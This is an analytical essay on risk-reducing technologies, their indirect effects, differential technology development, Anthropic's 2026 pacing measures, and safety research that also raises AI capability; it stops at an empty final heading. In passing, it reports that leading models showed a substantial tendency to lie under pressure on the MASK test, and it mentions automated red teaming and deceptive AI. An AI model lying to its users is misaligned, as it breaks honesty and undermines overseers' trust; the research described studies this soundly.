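# Indirect effects of risk-reducing technologies, and why general-purpose technologies are hard to anticipate

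## Risk-reducing technologies, their indirect effects, and general-purpose technologies

A risk-reducing technology is one that people advance because it lowers a risk. Examples include vaccines, seat belts, solar panels and programs that search software for security flaws. Such a technology usually also changes what other technologies can do, how its users behave and what their competitors decide, and some of these indirect effects raise risk again. In 2026, for example, an OpenAI model helped to identify a critical flaw in the web programming language PHP (Forlini, *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability*, 2026). The owners of computer systems rushed to install patches, which then brought down a network at the US National Security Agency, according to the director of national intelligence and other sources in CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*.

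Indirect effects are hardest to foresee when they arise through a technology as broad as electricity, computing or AI, because people other than its inventors think of most of its uses later.

### Kinds of risk-reducing technology

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed the most common classification at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. They start with risk-increasing technologies, which either harm society insidiously, like coal power, or have the potential to cause a catastrophe, like an engineered pathogen. Three kinds of technology can reduce these risks.

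A safety technology modifies a risky technology so that it does less harm. Anders Sandberg's main example in *Differential Technology Development* is carbon capture on fossil-fuel power plants. Another safety technology is the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Its history shows that even the intended effect of a safety technology isn't guaranteed. The locks became mandatory in the 1960s, but the military resented them, installation lagged for years, and someone may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

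A defensive technology lowers the harm from a risky technology without changing the risky technology itself. For example, a vaccine against an engineered pathogen leaves the pathogen unchanged. Sandberg also counts seat belts, crumple zones and airbags as defensive, because they leave the basic technology of the car alone. That is debatable for crumple zones, which are part of the car's structure, but the classification matters little for indirect effects, since a driver can respond to a crumple zone in the same way as to a seat belt.

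A substitute technology serves the same purpose as a riskier one. The standard example is solar power in place of coal, and another is the chemicals that replaced ozone-depleting substances. Sandberg adds the less familiar example of vaccines for wild animals. Some researchers want to use a living virus to spread these vaccines from animal to animal, which is cheap but creates an obvious biological hazard. A vaccine delivered without a virus could do the same job more safely.

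Self-spreading vaccines are a defensive technology against animal disease, but they increase biosecurity risk. Labels such as "defensive" and "risk-reducing" therefore only make sense relative to a stated risk, and do not describe a technology's overall effect.

So it helps to distinguish direct effects from higher-order effects. A technology's direct effect is the change its makers intended in the risk they were targeting. A higher-order effect is any further effect that comes through other technologies, people's behaviour or rivals' responses. When a program finds a security flaw and engineers fix it, the direct effect is that attackers have one fewer way in, and an outage during the repair is a higher-order effect. Higher-order effects can be large, and they can be beneficial. Sandberg reports that the price of solar modules has dropped by about 20% with every doubling of the total volume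 shipped. People who bought expensive early panels to cut their own emissions therefore also made later panels cheaper for everybody else, and that second effect may well be larger.

### Four routes to a higher-order effect

A higher-order effect that raises risk can arise in four ways.

1. Knowledge spills over into a dangerous capability, as when research on making an AI system safe also makes it more capable in general (a capability spillover).
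2. The technology combines with another, and the pair can do something dangerous that neither could do alone.
3. Users take more risk because they feel protected, as when a driver with a seat belt drives faster (risk compensation).
4. Rivals respond, for instance by cutting corners to keep up with a competitor whom better safety has allowed to move faster.

Spillovers and combinations change what is technically possible, even if no one becomes careless. Sandberg describes several ways this happens. One technology may depend on another, as the telescope depended on clear glass and the telegraph on electricity. Or it may change what an existing technology does, as when radio made the telephone mobile and computers brought programmable control to anything that runs on electricity. Technologies also affect each other indirectly, through society. An early technology attracts investment, sets standards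 that later products must meet, and shapes the regulations and public attitudes that later technologies face.

Risk compensation and rivalry, by contrast, depend on what people choose to do, so they can appear even when a technology, such as the seat belt, has no second use. The mechanism behind rivalry is familiar from economics. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper on competition between states, refers to a long literature in which competition leads actors to take greater risks. Each actor knows that if it holds back, a competitor may gain the benefits of going first.

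### A rough formula for risk

How large would an indirect effect have to be to cancel the direct one? A formula from hazard analysis gives a way to think about this. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide that brings the methods of safety engineering to AI, write it as:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hazard here means how severe and how common a source of danger is. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. A chemical plant can lower the risk from leaks by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), being located far from towns (exposure) or giving its workers protective clothing (vulnerability). Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation "notional" and use the multiplication sign only to indicate that the terms interact. Actually multiplying the terms is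 a simplification, but it gives a rough sense of the sizes involved.

In the chemical plant example, with invented numbers, new protective suits cut the workers' vulnerability by 40%. Because the suits work, managers let people spend 50% more time near the tanks. Later the plant switches to chemicals that are 20% more dangerous.

| | Hazard | Exposure | Vulnerability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
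| Before the suits | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| With the suits | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| More time near the tanks | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| More dangerous chemicals as well | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.08 |

After the first change in behaviour, the suits still reduce risk, but by only a quarter of the expected amount. After the second, the workers face more risk than they did without suits. If hazard stays fixed, the benefit disappears when 0.6 × exposure = 1, which means exposure of about 1.67, a rise of 67%. With the stronger chemicals, a rise of 39% is enough to cancel the benefit.

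More generally, a measure that cuts vulnerability by a fraction *v* leaves risk unchanged if exposure rises by *v*/(1 − *v*). If the measure cuts vulnerability by 10%, a rise in exposure of only 11% cancels the benefit. If it cuts vulnerability by 90%, exposure would have to grow tenfold. So changes in behaviour can easily undo a weak protective measure but will rarely undo a very strong one.

The size of the improvement also depends on whether one counts total risk or risk per hour of exposure. In the third row of the table, total risk has fallen by a tenth, but risk per hour of work near the tanks has fallen by 40%, and the plant presumably gains something from the extra hours. People usually expose themselves to more of a hazard because they benefit from doing so. A rise in exposure can therefore cancel a safety gain and still leave everyone satisfied, at least where the people who choose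 the extra risk are the ones who bear it.

The four routes affect different parts of the formula. Spillovers and rivalry mostly raise the hazard. Risk compensation can raise exposure or the hazard. A driver who feels safer may take worse roads, which increases exposure, or speed up, which increases the hazard because Hendrycks and Mazeika count speed as part of it. A dangerous combination may not appear in the calculation, because it can create a hazard that nobody had listed. The formula covers one hazard at a time, and Hendrycks and Mazeika add hazards together, weighting each by its probability. An analyst who replaces a toxic chemical with one that looks harmless will see the old risk fall to nearly zero, but that result won't show whether the replacement brings a new danger.

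Hendrycks and Mazeika also give a longer version of the formula, which divides the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability by the ability to cope with an accident or recover from it. Protection can indirectly reduce that ability. For example, a town that builds a flood wall might trust it enough to disband its rescue crews. Hazard, exposure and vulnerability may all look lower than before, but the town would be less able to recover if the wall failed. If people lost control of a very powerful AI system, their ability to cope might be zero, and the formula would put no limit on the risk.

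Even the longer version treats the terms as independent. Hendrycks and Mazeika stress that real accidents often involve feedback loops and several causes at once, so tracing a failure to a single root cause leaves out much of what produced it.

### Counterfactual speed-up

A protective technology's harmful side effect might have happened anyway, so it counts against the technology only to the extent that developing the technology made it happen sooner. This difference in timing is called the counterfactual speed-up.

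In another invented example, a vaccine laboratory publishes a method in 2030 that also makes a new weapon possible. Other laboratories would otherwise have published it in 2033. The weapon carries a 1% chance of disaster each year it exists. The chance of a disaster by 2060 is about 26% with the laboratory's paper and about 24% without it. The paper therefore adds about 2 percentage points, and blaming the laboratory for the full 26% overstates its contribution more than tenfold.

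The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which Sandberg discusses at length, holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops. If that is right, a research project can affect only when a dangerous capability arrives, though the difference in timing can be large. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and the workshops of his time could probably have made the parts, but engineers did not finish most of it until 1991. Sandberg calls such inventions "sleeping beauties". Independent inventors produce others at almost the same time, because the preconditions are in place and many people want the result. An early publication may bring a capability forward by months in a crowded field and by decades in a neglected one.

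However, a short speed-up isn't always harmless. If, in the vaccine laboratory example, a complete remedy for the weapon arrives in 2034, the paper lengthens the unprotected period from one year to four and raises the chance of disaster from 1% to about 4%. Three extra years of danger increase the risk by a much larger proportion when protection is close than when the danger would have lasted a long time anyway. Sandberg's historical example is that vaccines could in principle have been invented before long-range sea voyages, and would then have prevented the great pandemics in the Americas.

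The same discount applies to benefits. A vaccine that a competitor would have finished next year deserves credit for one year of protection. In practice, nobody observes the alternative date. Greig (2026) recounts in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that one of the PHP flaws had come up in a security audit in 2024, but the developers could not agree on a fix, and work on it stalled and restarted for months. A review by AI companies in August 2026 finally brought serious attention. AI clearly hastened the repair, but we can only guess by how much, because that depends on when the developers would have settled the matter by themselves.

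### General-purpose technologies

The economist Timothy Bresnahan (2010), in *Generality, Recombination and Re-Use*, defines a general-purpose technology as one that is widely used, is capable of continuing technical improvement, and enables further invention in the sectors that apply it. Electricity and computing are standard examples, and Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, treat the internet and AI as two more. The third property causes most of the difficulty in anticipating indirect effects, because those effects depend on inventions that other people have yet to make. Bresnahan asks whether the original inventor can know of uses that depend on future inventions, or even on industries that do not yet exist. Wide use also gives indirect effects many places to start, and steady improvement makes any assessment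 go out of date, but a careful analyst could perhaps allow for both. Sandberg favours steering technology by its expected effects, but he thinks this works best where a protective technology has mainly direct effects, and is less likely to work where the effects are several steps removed or the technology is general-purpose.

### Three views and the facts that divide them

There are three broad views on how to respond to these problems. Supporters of differential technology development want governments and funders to speed up risk-reducing technologies and slow down risk-increasing ones, so that protection arrives first. Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, take low-emission energy as evidence that this can be done and propose the same for synthetic biology and AI. A second view, mainly about AI, concerns individual research projects instead of whole technologies. Hendrycks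 and Mazeika warn that naïve safety work can backfire and ask researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, while others accept some capability spillover in exchange for useful safety work. Supporters of a third view want people to rely less on prediction and more on correcting course. They draw on the Collingridge dilemma, which *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes as a tension between knowledge and control, because nobody knows enough about a technology's effects while it is young enough to change easily.

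Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions of fact.

- How well can anyone foresee the uses of a general-purpose technology? If hardly at all, choosing an order in advance is mostly guesswork.
- How far has AI safety research advanced the capabilities of AI, once one subtracts what would have happened anyway?
- How often do protective technologies create new dangers in combination with others, and could people have seen those dangers coming?
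- Do people and rivals respond to added safety by taking more risk, and do they take enough to cancel the gain?
- Does a general-purpose technology help protection more than it helps harm? If it does, speeding it up may lower risk even though nobody can list its uses. If it doesn't, a protective purpose at the start is little comfort.

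## The case for choosing which technologies come first

Supporters of differential technology development start from the weakness of bans. Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that if a feasible technology could make a lot of money, it is probably impossible to stop everyone from developing it. The world has many independent powers, which see only part of what the others are doing, and a ban is especially hard to enforce on anything that needs no rare materials or large factories. A ban that is sometimes broken may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal if the banned technology is a tiny machine that copies itself in the wild. However, people have some influence over how fast each technology develops, and perhaps over the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom proposed using that influence, and called this approach "differential technological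 development".

The idea predates its name. Sandberg traces it to the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours. They also taught threatened cities to withstand sieges, hoping to make wars of aggression impractical.

### Why order can matter more than prohibition

Bans have a mixed record. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, and failed largely because code is easy to copy across borders. Drug production and use remain widespread after decades of prohibition. Sandberg adds that drug laws drastically reduced scientific research on the banned substances while criminals kept inventing new ones, so the bans mostly stopped law-abiding people. Other bans have worked better. A 1995 protocol outlawed blinding laser weapons before any army had used them, and most countries banned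 human reproductive cloning, which hardly anyone wanted.

Sandberg concludes from cases like these that a ban can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single body makes and enforces the decision. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight and have strong reasons to want it. None of the bans he looked at was completely effective, which is worrying if some future technology is both cheap and capable of ending civilisation.

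Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom gives up on bans too easily, since even a partial barrier has value. His example is nuclear power. Public opposition never stopped it altogether, but seems to have made some types of nuclear technology so expensive that nobody developed them. So commercial potential depends partly on public opinion, which weakens the premise that any profitable technology will get built.

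Bostrom (2019) points out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the timing of technologies matters even if every possible technology is certain to arrive. The sooner protection follows a danger, the less time people must depend on other countermeasures or on luck. The date also determines what kind of society receives an invention, so a later arrival is safer if societies are gradually getting better at handling dangerous technologies. Sandberg imagines a history in which space rockets came before nuclear weapons. Humanity might then have had settlements away from Earth, and a nuclear war would have been much less likely to kill everyone.

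Bostrom acknowledges that developing technologies in a good order cannot solve every problem by itself. It only provides more time when protection is much harder to develop than destruction, or when attackers keep the advantage even after every relevant technology is mature.

### What supporters want to speed up

Most supporters put more weight on speeding up protective technologies than on slowing down dangerous ones. This is partly for political reasons, since Sandberg notes that researchers fight any threat to their funding and welcome new money. Acceleration also has precedents. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably brought the atomic bomb and the moon landing forward by a decade or more, but each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget, so they are weak evidence of what an ordinary research grant can do. Solar power is a better model, because people developed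 it deliberately as a substitute and kept investing while it was still uncompetitive. Sandberg expects funding to achieve the most in neglected fields, where researchers learn the most from the first few studies.

Sandbrink et al. call the proposal "risk-sensitive innovation" and address it to governments, philanthropists and companies. In an earlier draft, Sandberg and his co-authors described it as one way of generating options, which decision-makers should then weigh more broadly. On this modest view, a funder can use the approach to notice that a protective technology is missing without accepting that it settles what to fund.

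Encryption is perhaps the clearest current example. Sandberg expects fully developed quantum computers to break nearly all of today's encryption, and organisations including Google and the US National Security Agency are racing to put resistant methods in place first. The threat is specific, the new methods counter it directly, and developers can start work years before it arrives. Biology offers similar opportunities on a smaller scale. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA could screen the sequences customers order, and better screening would have to do more than compare each order with a list of known pathogens.

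Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, supports a version that he calls defensive acceleration, or "d/acc". His *d/acc: one year later* (2025) calls for faster development of technologies that improve defence more than the ability to do harm, and that spread power instead of concentrating it in a small elite. His examples of a year's progress include open-source vaccines, prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, and greater attention to indoor air quality. A national surveillance network might prevent terrorist attacks and still fail Buterin's test, because it would strengthen whoever controls it.

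Buterin combines acceleration with other measures. *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (ChainCatcher, 2025) reports that he also proposed legal liability for the users, deployers and developers of AI, and a hardware-enforced "soft pause" that could cut the world's computing power by 90–99%.

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, sets out a more specific plan for AI. It proposes speeding up particular applications without waiting for general progress to produce them. Some, such as forecasting tools, would help people see problems coming. Others would help rivals reach agreements, for example through automated negotiation between laboratories or nations that would otherwise race. A third group would tackle specific dangers, for instance by automating research on how to make AI systems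 behave as intended. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest preparing the datasets now, building the user interfaces, removing obstacles to adoption, and persuading whoever allocates computing power to prioritise these uses. Each application could then come into use as soon as the underlying models are good enough.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that even a small speed-up could be crucial, because it might put a protective capability ahead of a dangerous one. Suppose, for illustration, that the protection is equally likely to arrive at any time from ten years before the danger to ten years after it. Finishing the protection one year sooner would change the order in only 5% of cases, but it would cut the average unprotected period from 2.5 years to about 2.0. Nearly all of that reduction comes from cases in which the protection still arrives after the danger, but a year less late. A given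 speed-up achieves more when the range of likely dates is narrower, so a few months matter more in a field where new capabilities arrive in quick succession.

The example assumes that the danger still arrives on its original date. If work that brings the protection forward by a year also brings the danger forward by a year, the gap between them stays the same. Forethought's methods reduce this problem, since a better interface for a forecasting tool does little to improve the underlying model. But they do not eliminate it, because a dataset that trains an AI system to do safety research could probably train it to do other research too.

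### When people can foresee the effects

Putting technologies in a good order requires some idea of what they will do. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He says differential technology development would make no sense if the colour of every ball came as a complete surprise. It needs clues, as if the balls had different textures that hinted at their colours.

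Sandberg names three conditions under which such clues tend to be available.

- *The risk follows from a defining feature of the technology.* Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so physicists could tell that a nuclear weapon would be more destructive than any other bomb long before they built one. Experiments that make a dangerous virus more transmissible likewise carry an obvious risk of accident and misuse.
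- *The technology improves by increments.* People can then scale up their experience with earlier versions. Sandberg predicted on this basis that large language models would enable new kinds of scam and disinformation, and that the falling cost of reading DNA would eventually make it almost impossible to keep one's genome private.
- *The technology spreads slowly, unevenly or under control.* Engineers can watch its effects in one place before it reaches everywhere else. Cars spread slowly enough for safety features to follow.

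He does not claim that these conditions usually hold. Experts have missed important uses even when it was their job to spot them, as Soviet censors did with the mathematics behind stealth aircraft.

Even if people foresee a danger, the policy needs a protective technology that works. Sandberg borrows three criteria from earlier writing on when technology can fix a social problem: it should act directly on the cause of the harm, people should be able to agree on whether it has succeeded, and it should improve on an existing technical core. Quantum-resistant encryption does well on all three. A technology meant to make people wiser would do badly on at least the second, since people disagree about what wisdom is.

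Sandberg's doubts about general-purpose technologies rest on their unpredictability and their often complicated mix of good and bad. Yet his own example of language models shows that some effects of such technologies can be foreseen. He could foresee that criminals would use the models for scams, but he could not have derived from that whether the models would do more harm than good overall. Predicting the scams is enough for a funder who wants to build a scam filter, but a funder who has to decide whether to speed up the whole technology needs to judge its overall effect.

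The effects of general-purpose technologies are hard to anticipate, which favours narrow projects. This difficulty also explains why the strongest cases for choosing which technologies come first come from encryption, energy and vaccines, where a protective technology acts on a known problem through a short chain of causes. Sandbrink et al. find that people can "sometimes" both anticipate effects and change the timing, and the successful examples support only that limited claim.

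### Disagreement over what counts as protective

Even people who know a technology well often disagree about whether it is protective. Nielsen reports that some informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" protective, because they might strengthen human thinking and help people keep up with future AI. Others think they are just as obviously dangerous, because a company or government could use them to influence or even dominate individuals. Both groups deny that there is any ambiguity, but for opposite reasons, so Nielsen takes their confidence as evidence against them.

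People disagree about surveillance in the same way. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom listed it among technologies that could reduce a wide range of dangers, because it makes necessary rules easier to enforce. In 2019 he described an extreme form in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI software flags suspicious behaviour. This might stop a lone attacker from destroying a city, though Bostrom acknowledges very serious potential downsides. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default, and notes that many people see it as a tool of tyranny. The dispute is partly about which risks to count, since surveillance that protects people from terrorists can also help a dictator control them.

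Bostrom's 2002 list includes superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thought humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that if it came early, it could help with the other dangers. For example, it would speed up progress in nanotechnology and so shorten the dangerous period between the first self-copying machines and adequate defences against them. Nielsen replies that this is far from obvious, because a superintelligence that helped attackers more than defenders would make matters worse. He suspects that few people now would call work on superintelligence protective. In 2002 many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about AI. By 2024 the reverse was true, and a classification that changes with public worries is a poor basis for spending large sums.

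Yet Nielsen himself finds it increasingly plausible that people may need superintelligent AI to develop protection against other dangers. On this view, staying in a vulnerable world carries risk every year, so caution about AI has a drawback as well as a benefit. Sandberg reports the same argument and describes it as widely debated, so the disagreement has continued even though the fashion has changed.

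Nielsen's other examples include missile shields, which some analysts thought would make nuclear war more likely, and vaccines, which a state could withhold from its enemies. He still thinks vaccines are protective on balance. He also cites geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which he says Bostrom treats as obviously harmful even though others see it as a possible remedy for climate change. But Bostrom advised only against forms of geoengineering that would let random individuals drastically change the climate by themselves. Someone could accept that advice and still support research on a method that only a large group of governments could deploy. Some disputes over whether a technology is protective or harmful shrink once people specify who could use it and for what.

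One reply to Nielsen is that many technologies still have a clear effect on risk. He himself gives the examples of fire-resistant building materials and better aircraft safety engineering. Bostrom thinks it is fairly obvious that people should not work on biological weapons, or on using lasers to enrich uranium, because a cheaper or smaller enrichment plant would make nuclear weapons easier to build. He would speed up work on monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programmes. Detecting secret programmes is a kind of surveillance, but stating the purpose so narrowly removes much of the objection.

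The reply works well for existing technologies with a limited purpose. It is less useful for the decisions the policy was meant to guide, which concern the long-run effects of investing in something new. Sandberg suggests that people disagree more about the consequences of a technology than about what makes things safer. Nielsen's conversations suggest the opposite, at least for technologies that don't exist yet, although he offers them as personal experience, not a survey.

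Nielsen doesn't reject the policy. He wants funders to reassess regularly whether a line of work is still protective, and to get independent assessments from people with different backgrounds. He also suggests trying prediction markets and studying history to learn which technologies had surprising effects. Regular reassessment lets funders stop supporting a project that has turned out badly, but it is less useful against a method that is already public.

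### The unilateralist's curse

Some actions need only one person to take them, such as telling a secret or releasing a new organism into the environment. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of such actions to happen even when they are a mistake. When several well-meaning people each judge whether an action would do more good than harm, their judgements vary, and the person most optimistic about the action goes ahead. The more people who could act alone, the more likely it is that one of them misjudges the action. Without coordination or shared information, this probability approaches certainty as the number of people grows.

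Sandberg argues that the unilateralist's curse becomes an advantage for protective technology. A beneficial project can go ahead even if several funders wrongly turn it down, because it needs only one that sees its value. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt similarly note that a single group can often accelerate a helpful application, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may need wide agreement.

But the blessing depends on the project being as good as it looks. Suppose a protective project has a hidden effect that makes it harmful on balance, and 20 funders assess it independently. If each has a 10% chance of missing the problem and approving the project, the chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, so the curse applies again. This can happen even when every funder is careful.

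Requiring several approvals would help. In the table below, each funder has a 10% chance of approving the harmful project and a 40% chance of approving a good one.

| Approvals needed, out of 20 funders | Harmful project proceeds | Good project proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 61% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 32% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 4% | 95% |

With these numbers, requiring five approvals blocks nearly all the harmful projects and only one good project in 20. The blessing matters little here, because good projects hardly need it. It matters more for a good but unfashionable project that most experts would reject. If each funder has only a 10% chance of approving such a project, requiring five approvals would block it 96% of the time, as often as it blocks the harmful one.

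The calculation also assumes that the funders make their mistakes independently. In practice they read the same papers and consult the same experts. If all 20 always made the same mistakes, the harmful project would proceed only 10% of the time, but requiring several approvals would not reduce that chance. The worst case is an unforeseeable side effect that depends on a later invention. Each funder's chance of wrongly approving the project is then close to 100%, and adding funders or requiring more approvals won't help. Assessors with different backgrounds, which Nielsen asks for, should make shared mistakes less likely, but they couldn't foresee such a side effect either.

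### Anthropic's attempt to slow down

Slowing down a dangerous technology is harder to do alone, as a recent case in AI shows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for AI capabilities to advance more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, he proposed legislation and announced steps that Anthropic was taking by itself.

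Anthropic put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports a delay of at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches human values and intentions. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted it. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him calling the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

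The six-week delay seems to postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because Anthropic's other research and development continues in the meantime. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate of two to three days, based on modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

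Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to research how to make future models more capable. AI systems now do a growing share of such research, so the rule is meant as a first step towards limiting how fast they can improve their successors. Lifland reports that if the rule stayed in force throughout a rapid AI takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The shorter wait therefore achieves more than the longer postponement, presumably because it applies again to each new model.

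Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would delay the first of the same two milestones by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The estimate assumes the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, and the group stresses that the figures are highly uncertain.

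Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day rule hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations of models remained before Anthropic lost control, and nothing else advanced during the waits, the rule would gain only 84 days. He wants the company to stop unconditionally. Amodei considers stopping infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the technology has great benefits. Lifland's group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. It thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. If the talks failed, it would resume as slowly as it could without losing to China.

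These estimates cover only when dangerous capabilities arrive, but the case for ordering depends on how far protection has advanced by then. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to projects focused on alignment. That transfer could matter more than the six weeks, because it moves people from capability research to protective work. How much it helps depends on whether the alignment projects also make the models more capable.

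## Two views of safety research that also makes AI more capable

Alignment work is often hard to separate from work on capabilities. A model that follows instructions more reliably is safer and also easier to sell. Some researchers therefore want safety work to avoid improving capabilities wherever it can. Others think that the most useful safety methods nearly always improve capabilities somewhat, and that refusing to work on them would do more harm than good.

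### Protecting the balance

Hendrycks and Mazeika begin by observing that intelligence can help or harm safety. A more intelligent model makes fewer blunders, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it. An intelligent agent may still be dishonest or cruel. Improving general capabilities, meaning performance on typical reasoning, prediction and decision-making tasks, therefore has a mixed effect on safety.

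A team can improve a model's safety score in two ways. For example, a team that wants a model to be better at anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike those it learned from, can improve that skill alone. Or it can build a better model all round, which will usually detect anomalies better too. The second approach also adds capability whose effect on safety is unclear, and other developers were going to build better all-round models anyway, so the team has added little. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety research to improve safety by more than it would have improved by default. They show that this is possible with image classifiers. More accurate classifiers tend to detect anomalies better, but some methods improve detection without changing accuracy much.

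They ask researchers to measure a method's effect on both safety and general capability, and to show that the balance between them improves. More cautious researchers should go further and avoid improving general capability, because a project can improve the balance and still make dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. Another reason is that people with strong incentives to build capable models will easily convince themselves that the balance is improving.

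Hendrycks and Mazeika give truthfulness as one example of a safety goal whose pursuit can also make AI more capable. A model can become more truthful by getting more facts right (accuracy), stating its confidence correctly (calibration) or asserting only what it believes (honesty). Work on accuracy advances general capability, so they advise safety researchers to concentrate on calibration and honesty. They have a similar worry about teaching models what users prefer. Users prefer smarter models, so training a chatbot to please them on summaries, questions and programming tasks may mainly make it smarter. Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather model lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge.

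Later research supports the distinction between honesty and accuracy. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Safety Research* reports that larger models were more accurate but no more honest on MASK, a 2025 test that measures the two separately. Most leading models did well on existing truthfulness tests, yet showed a substantial tendency to lie under pressure. Greater capability therefore doesn't automatically bring honesty, but work that makes models more honest may still add to their capability, and customers would presumably pay for more honest models.

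Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that the rest of the field will supply those models, and that there are plenty of neglected safety problems to work on in the meantime. They are also unconvinced by teams that trust their own motives and so want to race ahead. They argue that a large lead is hard to keep, and that spending the same money on safety might reduce risk more.

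Few methods fit their advice, because few people will use a safety method that makes a model worse. Adversarial training, which exposes a model to inputs designed to fool it, makes image classifiers harder to fool but less accurate and more expensive to train. Most image classifiers in practical use are trained without it. An ideal method would therefore make a model safer with almost no effect on its capabilities or the expense of training it.

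The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks co-founded, still had a version of the stricter rule in late 2026. It does not pursue research that "improves safety as a result of improving a model's underlying general capabilities". *Safety and General Capabilities*, part of an AI safety textbook, similarly advises researchers to watch for spillovers and to speed up safety more than capability. The Center's wording does not clearly rule out safety work that also improves capabilities, such as a tool for understanding models that also helps engineers improve them. The Center also publishes capability tests, including Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index, which measures how far AI can automate remote work. These tests can warn people of danger, but Hendrycks and Mazeika observe that good benchmarks spur large research efforts.

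### A questionnaire for research papers

Hendrycks and Mazeika also propose a 15-question form for authors to fill in about their own papers. Eight questions concern the long-term effect on advanced AI, such as which dangers the work reduces and whether competitive pressure would stop people from using it. Six concern the balance between safety and capability. Authors explain how the work improves safety more than capability, and name a way it could hasten general capabilities or a catastrophe. They also tick boxes if, for example, the work advances ordinary capability tasks or helps with general goals such as planning, efficiency or helpfulness. In the last question, authors can add doubts and clarifications.

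The answers vary a good deal. Representation engineering is a technique for finding the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to a concept such as honesty, and then strengthening or weakening them. The researchers who introduced it in 2023 answered that it only nudges the behaviour of an existing model, so it doesn't broadly improve capability. The drawback they named was that people might worry less about deceptive AI, and companies or countries might then race harder. But they also reported a record score on a test of truthfulness, and truthfulness was the goal Hendrycks and Mazeika had used to illustrate spillovers.

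A 2024 paper on automated red teaming, in which programs search for prompts that make a model misbehave, also concedes that making models more reliable would encourage people to let them act more autonomously.

*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) acknowledges a more direct spillover. It studies how an AI system should learn from several teachers with different expertise, using simulated teachers. When the task was to make a simulated figure walk, the average score rose from 259 to 890 if the most expert teacher answered each question instead of a random one. The paper says that progress on this problem may improve training from human feedback in general, because systems could learn from less feedback or learn more kinds of task. In this experiment, the higher score is an improvement both in learning from feedback and in capability.

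The drawbacks named in the papers on representation engineering and red teaming concern what people might do, which the tick boxes on capability do not cover. When authors admit a drawback against their own interest, that is some evidence that it is real, but a form with no ticks is much weaker evidence that there are no drawbacks, because authors decide for themselves how much a drawback matters. For example, Hendrycks and Mazeika completed a sample form for a set of 25 text-based games that test whether AI agents behave morally. They disclosed that the project had made a widely used software library more efficient, which "contributes to general capabilities research", but left the relevant box empty on the grounds that the change was minor and other tools already offered similar gains.

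That may well be right, but it is a judgement about what would have happened anyway, and readers cannot check it from a form. Authors also cannot report uses that other people find later. The sample form for adversarial training records that the original method made image classifiers less accurate, but that other researchers later used adversarial training to improve language models. The form is useful for showing readers how the authors reasoned, but it is little help in judging the size of a spillover. The papers discussed here are also a poor sample of the field, since Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote both the representation engineering paper and the red-teaming paper.

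### The case for accepting some spillover

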